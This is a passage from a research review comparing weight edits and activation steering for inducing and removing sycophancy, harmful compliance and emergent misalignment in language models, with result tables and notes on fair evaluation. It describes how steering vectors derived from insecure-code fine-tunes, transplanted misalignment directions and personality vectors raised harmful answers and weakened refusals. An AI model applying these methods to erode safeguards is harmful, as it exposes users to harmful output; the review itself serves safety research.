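and fit preference as (αm + β)D(m) + c and utility as β′D(m) + c′, with separate values of m₀, L and p for negative m. The fits were close, with R² above 0.95 in most cases. But a preference curve has nine adjustable numbers, and the formula can make preference level off or fall back, depending on p. The close fits therefore show that the formula describes the curves well, without giving much support to the explanation.

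The next table shows how the methods performed when the models wrote or chose their own answers. An automated judge scored power-seeking from 0 to 4. The AxBench score, from 0 to 2, combines expression of the concept with relevance and fluency. All the trained interventions were trained on example answers in the usual way. The untrained vector is a difference between average activations.

| Model and intervention | Psychopathy test | Power-seeking | AxBench |
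|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, none | 50% | 1.87 | 0.50 |
| Gemma, direct weight change | 100% | 3.50 | 1.45 |
| Gemma, LoRA | 100% | 3.41 | 1.52 |
| Gemma, trained vector | 97% | 3.30 | 1.45 |
| Gemma, untrained vector | 53% | 2.95 | 1.06 |
| Qwen, none | 50% | 2.24 | 0.47 |
| Qwen, direct weight change | 97% | 3.53 | 1.13 |
| Qwen, LoRA | 99% | 3.05 | 1.32 |
| Qwen, trained vector | 97% | 3.58 | 1.58 |
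| Qwen, untrained vector | 55% | 3.17 | 1.00 |

Whether a method was trained mattered more than whether it changed weights or activations. The trained steering vectors roughly matched the weight edits, while the untrained ones hardly changed scores on the psychopathy test. Small differences are weak evidence, because that test had 100 questions and the AxBench test had only eight per concept. Many comparisons use a trained weight edit and an untrained steering vector, so they may measure the benefit of training rather than the difference between editing weights and steering activations.

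### Inputs unlike the training data

The test questions in this study came from the same datasets as the training questions. Based on the rank-one example, weight edits and steering should look most alike under these conditions, because v·h may vary little across similar inputs. On a new kind of input, v·h could fall to zero or change sign, which would remove or reverse the weight edit's effect but leave the steering vector unchanged. Xu and colleagues did not test this, and they describe multi-turn reasoning and safety-critical content as largely unexplored.

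Continued steering can have unwanted effects. Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) report in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* that standard steering vectors shift behaviour in the wrong direction on many inputs. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built steering interventions from English examples and tested them on prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The intended concept often appeared as strongly as in English, but the answers became less relevant and less fluent, which a test of the target trait alone would have missed.

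Research on skills gives some evidence that simple interventions can transfer well. When Sinii and colleagues trained models on school mathematics problems and tested them on harder competition problems, constant vectors and LoRA adapters both beat full fine-tuning on the same three of four models. The researchers suggest that training fewer parameters reduces overfitting. This might help with traits too, but a trait like sycophancy should appear in only some conversations, whereas mathematics problems all call for the same skill.

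### Practical trade-offs

The choice of intervention also depends on how developers run and share the model. A LoRA adapter can stay separate or be merged into the weights, so there are three main options.

| | Steering vector | Separate LoRA adapter | Edit merged into the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Averaging activations, or training | Training | Usually training, then one addition |
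| Extra work at run time | One vector addition per steered layer | Two thin matrix products per edited matrix | None |
| Turning it off | Skip the addition | Unload the adapter | Subtract the stored edit |
| Separate strength for each user | Yes | Yes | Only with several copies of the model |
| What a recipient needs | Code that changes activations | Software that supports adapters | Ordinary model software |

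An untrained steering vector can be prepared quickly, and *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) reports about 15 minutes for its method. Weights can also be edited without training. *Steer2Edit* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) converts a steering vector v into rank-one edits of individual attention heads and neurons. For a component with weights W and input h, the edit adds v in proportion to v·(Wh), which measures how far the component's output already points along v. The method strengthens components that usually support the trait, weakens those that oppose it and leaves most others alone. At equal performance on unrelated tasks, it outperformed the strongest ordinary steering method by 17.2% on safety and 9.8% on truthfulness.

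An edit merged into the weights adds no running time, but a separate adapter can slow the model noticeably. In a test on an Nvidia H100 chip, *EpiLoRA* (2026) found that one adapter added 38% to a layer's running time with vLLM, a common program for serving models, and 11% with the paper's own method. Steering usually slows the model only a little. He and colleagues found that their run-time edit kept generation close to its normal speed.

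An intervention kept separate from the model's weights is easy to adjust. In *Constitutional adapters*, Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) suggest that a provider could raise the strength of a safety adapter for a user who repeatedly tries to get around a model's refusals, without retraining the model or ending the conversation. Someone who merges an edit into the weights can still reverse it by subtracting the same numbers, apart from small rounding errors, but only if they have kept the edit or the original weights.

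Merging is the simplest way to share an edited model, because the recipient needs no special software. It also makes the edit harder to notice or remove. A developer can share a constant steering vector in the same way by storing it in the model as a bias, although many current models have no bias at the relevant point and would need one added.

Further training after any of these interventions may change its effect. A merged edit becomes part of the weights that training adjusts, so later fine-tuning can weaken it, as ordinary fine-tuning does to safety behaviour. A vector stored separately stays the same while the model it is applied to changes. He et al. took edits chosen for three original models and applied them, without retuning, to versions that had since undergone preference training. Accuracy rose in six of nine cases and fell in three. Lowet and Kurzeja had more success transferring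 interventions from base models to the chat models derived from them. In three model families, interventions trained directly on the chat model did not consistently work better than those transferred from its base model.

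## How well do induced sycophancy, harmfulness and misalignment generalise?

Trained weight edits and trained steering vectors worked about equally well in Xu and colleagues' single-layer experiments, but the test questions there came from the same datasets as the training questions. To find out whether an induced trait generalises, researchers have to test it under less familiar conditions. There are four separate tests:

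- New prompts: the questions cover topics or situations absent from the data behind the edit.
- New answer formats: an edit built or tuned on multiple-choice answers has to work in free text, or the reverse.
- Other models: in the weaker form of this test, researchers repeat the whole procedure on another model. In the stronger form, they build a vector in one model and add it to another.
- Other traits: researchers measure traits other than the one the edit targets.

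When an edit is meant to correct one habit, a change in another trait counts as a failure, but in emergent misalignment that spread is the effect being studied. An edit that works on one test can also fail on another. *From Weights to Activations* (2026), a review of ways to adapt models, reports that steering vectors built from activation differences are reliable on familiar data but give mixed results on unfamiliar prompts.

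### One direction in one weight matrix

Noël (2026), in *Sycophancy Is Often a Single-Layer Phenomenon*, edited sycophancy directly in a model's weights, without fine-tuning and without examples of sycophantic replies. The method uses singular value decomposition, which writes a weight matrix as a sum of rank-one parts, ordered from largest to smallest:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

For an input h, the first part adds σ₁(v₁·h)u₁ to the matrix's output. Compressing this dominant direction lowers σ₁, and amplifying it raises σ₁. If σ₁ is 10 and v₁·h is 0.5, the first part adds 5u₁, and lowering σ₁ by 40% reduces this to 3u₁. As with other rank-one weight edits, the size of the change depends on the input.

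Compressing the dominant direction of a single MLP matrix steadily reduced sycophancy in ten of eleven open chat models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. A companion paper, Noël's *Belief Without Justification*, reports reductions of 31 to 77 percentage points. Amplifying the direction raised sycophancy by 18 points on otherwise neutral prompts. The edit failed on the eleventh model, Mistral-7B-v0.3, where the behaviour is spread over many directions. Noël predicted this failure from the model's singular values.

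Strong compression also affected other abilities. The more the dominant direction stands out from the rest of the matrix, the weaker the compression must be to remain safe. On Gemma-4-E2B-it, a small Google model, the edit both reduced sycophancy and improved reasoning.

The method passes the weaker form of the other-models test on ten of the eleven models. The stronger form doesn't apply, because each direction comes from the weights of the model being edited. The evidence on answer formats is more limited, because Noël measured sycophancy by forced choice, where the model picks from a set of given answers instead of writing its own.

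### What a forced choice misses

A forced-choice score can change because a model starts to prefer one answer letter. *Don't Blame The Preferences* used activation steering to push SmolLM3-3B, a small open model, along a sycophancy direction while it answered 300 questions with options A and B. Adding the direction and subtracting it both lowered the sycophancy score, while the odds of choosing A over B rose about 34-fold in one case and fell about 30-fold in the other. Random directions of the same size changed those odds by less than a factor of two.

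A letter preference can lower the score in both cases. If A is the sycophantic answer to half the questions, a model that always picks A scores 50%, however sycophantic it is otherwise. A model that started at 80% would therefore look less sycophantic if steering made it strongly prefer either letter. When the researchers steered only the assistant's turn, the letter preference nearly disappeared, and so did the effect on sycophancy.

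This problem can't explain all of Noël's results. With balanced letters, a letter preference pulls the score towards 50%, so it can lower the score by at most 50 points, but some reductions were larger. Compressing and amplifying the direction also had opposite effects, which suggests a real change in deference.

A model can score well on a sycophancy test by becoming more disagreeable in general. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) tested a steering direction calculated as a difference between average activations. The direction reduced sycophantic agreement, but it also made the model less likely to affirm true statements, such as that the earth is round. On a test that contains only false statements, this would look like a complete success.

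Another gap is that a choice between two answers can show sycophantic agreement but not flattery. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) used steering to separate sycophantic agreement, sycophantic praise and genuine agreement. Even sycophantic agreement may have more than one form. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* reports that silencing certain attention heads in Gemma-2-2B raised sycophancy from 28% to 81% but hardly changed factual accuracy. When users stated opinions rather than false facts, the model used the same heads but represented its agreement along a direction orthogonal to the one it used for false facts.

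### Steering and weight vectors for sycophancy

Steering can work on new prompts and still give uneven results in a new format. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) studied sycophancy and six other behaviours in four chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. For each behaviour, Raj built a direction from one set of questions, chose the layer and strength using other data, and fixed both before the final test. Raj considered only strengths that kept the loss of accuracy on three knowledge and reasoning tests within a set limit.

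The effects on the final questions closely followed those on the selection questions, with a rank correlation of 0.945. Abilities were harder to preserve. When accuracy was allowed to fall by at most 1 percentage point, only 37.5% of the chosen settings kept both the behavioural effect and the required accuracy on fresh data, compared with 72.7% when the limit was 3 points. These behavioural scores all came from two-choice questions, and the effects carried over unevenly to free text. Some settings that met the accuracy limit still damaged abilities outside the three tests it covered.

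Success also depends on where and how researchers steer. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) compared three places to steer in Gemma3-4B and Llama3.2-3B. Steering a few attention heads in the middle layers worked best, as measured by how often a user's challenge turned a correct answer into a wrong one. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) found no direction that reliably controlled this behaviour in the two models it tested. A single failed vector is therefore weak evidence that steering can't control sycophancy.

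A vector built for another purpose may even work better than one built from sycophancy data. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) steered two chat models towards personas marked by doubt or scrutiny, using vectors made for general role-play. These vectors reduced sycophancy 68% to 98% as much as a vector built from sycophancy data but, unlike that vector, preserved accuracy when the user was right. Steering towards agreeable personas did not produce a matching increase in sycophancy.

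A method that induces sycophancy may not be able to remove it. In *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), adding activation directions to a neutral model reproduced 98% of the behavioural shift for one kind of sycophancy and 86% for another, but removing the same directions from a sycophantic model changed its behaviour by less than 7%. The paper's explanation is that the model represents sycophancy redundantly, so other directions can still produce it.

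A judge scored free-text answers from a model with Perin and colleagues' task vector at nearly 90 out of 100 for sycophancy. Steering can make a model about as sycophantic. A Stanford student project, *CS 224R Final Report*, used a steering vector to raise a similar score from 4 to 90 while keeping the answers coherent. The set-ups differed, so the scores show only that both methods can reach the upper end of a judge's scale.

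Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, found a larger loss of quality when they steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours. For a group of misaligned traits that included sycophancy and deception, trait expression scored 71.3 out of 100 with steering and 69.4 with prompting. But across all behaviours, coherence averaged 49.3 with steering and about 88 with prompting, and the steered answers often strayed from the question. As steering strength increased, coherence fell, while trait expression rose at first and then declined, so the average probably understates what a well-chosen strength could achieve.

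Kasliwal and colleagues independently tested contrastive weight steering on refusal. They compared a vector that changes every linear layer with a version restricted to a circuit, a small set of weights important for refusal. They tuned the full vector so that both edited models refused harmful requests at similar rates. At that strength, the full vector almost always caused more refusals of harmless requests than the restricted one, so its effect generalised too widely.

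### Harmful answers from a fine-tune and from its activations

Cao and colleagues compared a weight change with a steering vector derived from the same training run. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on 6,000 examples of insecure code, using a LoRA adapter. To compute the steering vector, they gave the original and fine-tuned models the same coding requests and, for each layer, averaged the difference in activations over the tokens of each prompt and then over the prompts. They steered the original model by adding three times this average at four of its 64 layers while it read a prompt and for the next three steps of its answer.

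The tests used two sets of harmful requests, StrongREJECT and HEx-PHI, which cover subjects such as fraud, violence and disinformation. The table shows the percentage of all requests that received a harmful and coherent answer.

| Model | StrongREJECT, original | StrongREJECT, fine-tuned | StrongREJECT, steered | HEx-PHI, fine-tuned | HEx-PHI, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.0% | 11.5% | 18.2% | 21.7% | 27.0% |
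| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.3% | 13.4% | 19.8% | 26.3% | 39.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.0% | 19.8% | 23.3% | 28.7% | 35.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 1.6% | 21.7% | 57.5% | 32.7% | 62.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.9% | 1.9% | 11.2% | 6.7% | 15.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.2% | 0.6% | 20.4% | 8.0% | 34.0% |

Steering produced more coherent harmful answers than fine-tuning on every model and both benchmarks, though not in every category. On Qwen3.5-27B, steering led in three of StrongREJECT's six categories, tied on sexual content, and fell slightly behind on violence and on hate and harassment.

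The steering vector passes the new-prompts test, since its data contained only coding requests. It also did better on answer format than the fine-tuned model, which often put unrequested code into its harmful answers. On StrongREJECT, the fine-tuned model averaged 40 out of 100 for such content, compared with 11 for the steered model. When asked for fake shop reviews, for example, the fine-tuned model produced incoherent Python code. The comparison passes only the weaker form of the other-models test, because the researchers built a new vector for each model.

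These results are evidence against any general claim that weight changes spread further than activation shifts. The weight change and the steering vector came from the same examples and the same fine-tune, yet the vector affected at least as many unrelated requests.

The experiment doesn't establish the opposite claim. The researchers added three times the average activation shift but left the fine-tune at its normal strength, λ = 1. On Llama, fine-tuning barely increased harmful answers, so a stronger task vector might have closed much of the gap. They also compared steering layers on the StrongREJECT test questions themselves, and the chosen layers gave the best result. In that comparison, Qwen3.5-27B gave 33.6% harmful answers at the listed setting, compared with 23.3% in the main results, a difference larger than steering's lead over the fine-tune on that benchmark.

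A control experiment gave the reverse result, in which the weight change affected unrelated requests but the average activation shift did not. After fine-tuning on secure code, Qwen3.5-27B gave harmful answers to 9.9% of StrongREJECT requests and 15.0% of HEx-PHI requests. The steering vector built from that fine-tune produced no harmful answers, and almost all its answers were coherent.

### Misalignment depends on the training method

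In *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) found that the same data can produce very different weight changes. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the insecure-code data with either LoRA or full fine-tuning, then asked eight general questions that did not mention code. The table shows the percentage of all answers that were both coherent and misaligned, with medical-advice results for comparison.

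| Training data | Method | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | LoRA, rank 32 | 3.4% |
| Insecure code | Full fine-tuning | 0.3% |
| Harmful medical advice | Full fine-tuning | 22.1% |
| Good medical advice | Full fine-tuning | 1.0% |

The difference on insecure code appeared across four training seeds. Full fine-tuning still produced little misalignment when the learning rate or the number of passes through the data changed. In a separate series, misalignment fell from 10.4% with a rank-1 adapter to 7.4% at rank 8, 5.1% at rank 32 and 1.3% at rank 64.

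Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a low-rank adapter has too little capacity to learn insecure coding as a separate skill, so it instead strengthens a misaligned persona the model already contains. This makes insecure code more likely but also affects other answers. A larger update can learn the narrow task without strengthening the persona. This account doesn't apply equally to all models. The 7B and 14B versions showed little misalignment at any rank, and other researchers have misaligned GPT-4o by fully fine-tuning it on insecure code. The medical result also shows that full fine-tuning doesn't always prevent misalignment.

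A task vector therefore depends on how the model was fine-tuned as well as on the data. The rates of 3.4% and 0.3% come from two task vectors, applied at λ = 1, that were made from the same model and the same examples. Testing only one of them could give a misleading answer about whether an "insecure-code vector" causes broad misalignment.

The size of the weight change does not explain the difference. When Drake and Eberstadt penalised large changes during full fine-tuning, the rate of misaligned answers stayed at or below 1.1%, while the insecure coding behaviour disappeared.

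Contrastive vectors may also depend on the training method. Drake and Eberstadt measured how each fine-tune moved activations along a direction linked to misaligned answers. With LoRA, insecure code moved them towards misalignment (cosine 0.11), while secure code hardly moved them along this direction. Subtracting the secure fine-tune from the insecure one should therefore preserve the movement. With full fine-tuning, both datasets moved activations slightly away from misalignment (average cosines of about −0.07), so subtraction should cancel most of the movement and leave little misalignment to add or remove.

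When the training prompts described the insecure code as a legitimate security exercise, misaligned answers after LoRA training fell from 4.75% to 0%. The share of the model's coherent code that was insecure also fell, but only from 28% to 10%.

### Moving a misalignment direction between models

Drake and Eberstadt also ran the stronger form of the other-models test on an activation direction. They took the misalignment direction from one model and added it to another that shared only its pre-training. On average across three seeds, 2.83% of answers were misaligned, compared with about 1.1% for random directions. A fourth seed gave too few misaligned answers to calculate a direction. The direction therefore passes the test, but its effect is small. The rate is close to the 3.4% from LoRA training, but the comparison is not fair because the researchers chose the steering strength from a range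 and tested the adapter only at its normal strength.

In a model misaligned by training on medical advice, removing the model's own misalignment direction reduced misaligned answers from 21.4% to 9.8%, but removing the direction found with insecure code did not reduce them. A vector made from one narrow task may therefore not correct the effects of another, even when the two models share a broad trait.

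Steering can also cause misalignment when the steering directions don't come from a narrowly fine-tuned model. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* found a small set of activation directions in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct by running the model on the same text under two system prompts, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other as careful. When these directions were added, up to 45.4% of the model's answers were misaligned, more than in the fine-tuned model used for comparison. A random vector of equal length had no such effect. Three edits to the weights of a misaligned model failed to remove its underlying tendency towards misalignment. This is further evidence against a general advantage for weight edits, although all the results come from one model.

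### Side effects on other traits

A steering vector can increase harmful behaviour even when the trait it targets sounds safe. In *Persona Non Grata*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) steered models towards combinations of the Big Five personality traits and then made harmful requests. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, steering towards high conscientiousness and high agreeableness produced unsafe answers to 81.8% of requests, compared with 3.8% when a prompt described the same personality.

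The researchers matched the two methods for how strongly the model expressed the personality on harmless prompts, so strength alone does not explain the difference. Llama's conscientiousness direction points partly away from its refusal direction, which offers a partial explanation. The effect depended on the model. With steering, about 10% to 12% of answers were unsafe on Gemma-3-27B and 2% to 5% on Qwen3.5-27B, whatever the personality.

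This is a clear failure of the other-traits test on Llama, and a personality questionnaire would not have revealed it. Sun and colleagues' personality vectors changed the same two traits in the same model by editing its weights. Testing the edited model on these harmful requests would show whether weight vectors have the same side effect.

### What makes a comparison fair

A comparison of the two methods should start from the same examples, as Cao and colleagues' experiment did, and use the same test questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* notes that the original insecure-code study found 20% misaligned answers on eight selected questions but only 6% on a set of 48 questions. Two papers can therefore report very different rates for the same behaviour because they used different questions.

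Comparisons of how well methods generalise should also account for how strongly each method is applied. Suppose a weight edit produces a trait in 80% of answers to familiar questions and 40% of answers to new ones, while a steering vector produces it in 50% and 25%. The weight edit has the larger effect on new questions, but both methods keep half of their effect. A stronger steering vector might match the weight edit on both sets.

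It is fairer to test each intervention at many strengths and compare effects on new questions where the effects on familiar questions are equal. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) has a design suited to this. It induces an unsafe persona by fine-tuning or steering, varies the steering layer and strength, and relates the persona's rates on familiar and unfamiliar topics. Matching on harmless prompts, as Li and colleagues do, is another way to separate a trait's strength from its side effects.

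The results must also include coherence, because a model that gives incoherent answers can look safe. When Cao and colleagues steered a wider range of layers in Qwen3.5-27B at strength 1, all 313 answers were coherent and only one was misaligned. At strength 2.5, 37.4% were misaligned. At strength 5, none counted as misaligned, but only four were coherent. A study that tested only one of these strengths could therefore misjudge the effects of steering.

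The choice of denominator matters for the same reason. In a larger run of Drake and Eberstadt's transplant, misalignment was 3.55% of all answers but 4.92% of coherent ones. The first rate measures how often the edited model causes harm overall, and the second how often it does so when its answers are coherent. A comparison of two methods should report both rates, or at least use the same one for each method.

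Researchers should choose layers and strengths using different questions from those in the final test, as Raj did. Raj also compared each steering direction with random directions of equal length and with directions built from shuffled labels, and weight edits need equivalent controls.

A comparison of steering with weight edits needs to include several methods of each. Xu and colleagues found that training a steering vector can make it much more effective than computing it by averaging activations, and the sycophancy results also depended on the layer, the attention heads and the positions in the text. If a comparison includes only one fine-tune, its conclusion about insecure code could reverse depending on whether that fine-tune used a rank-1 adapter or updated every weight.
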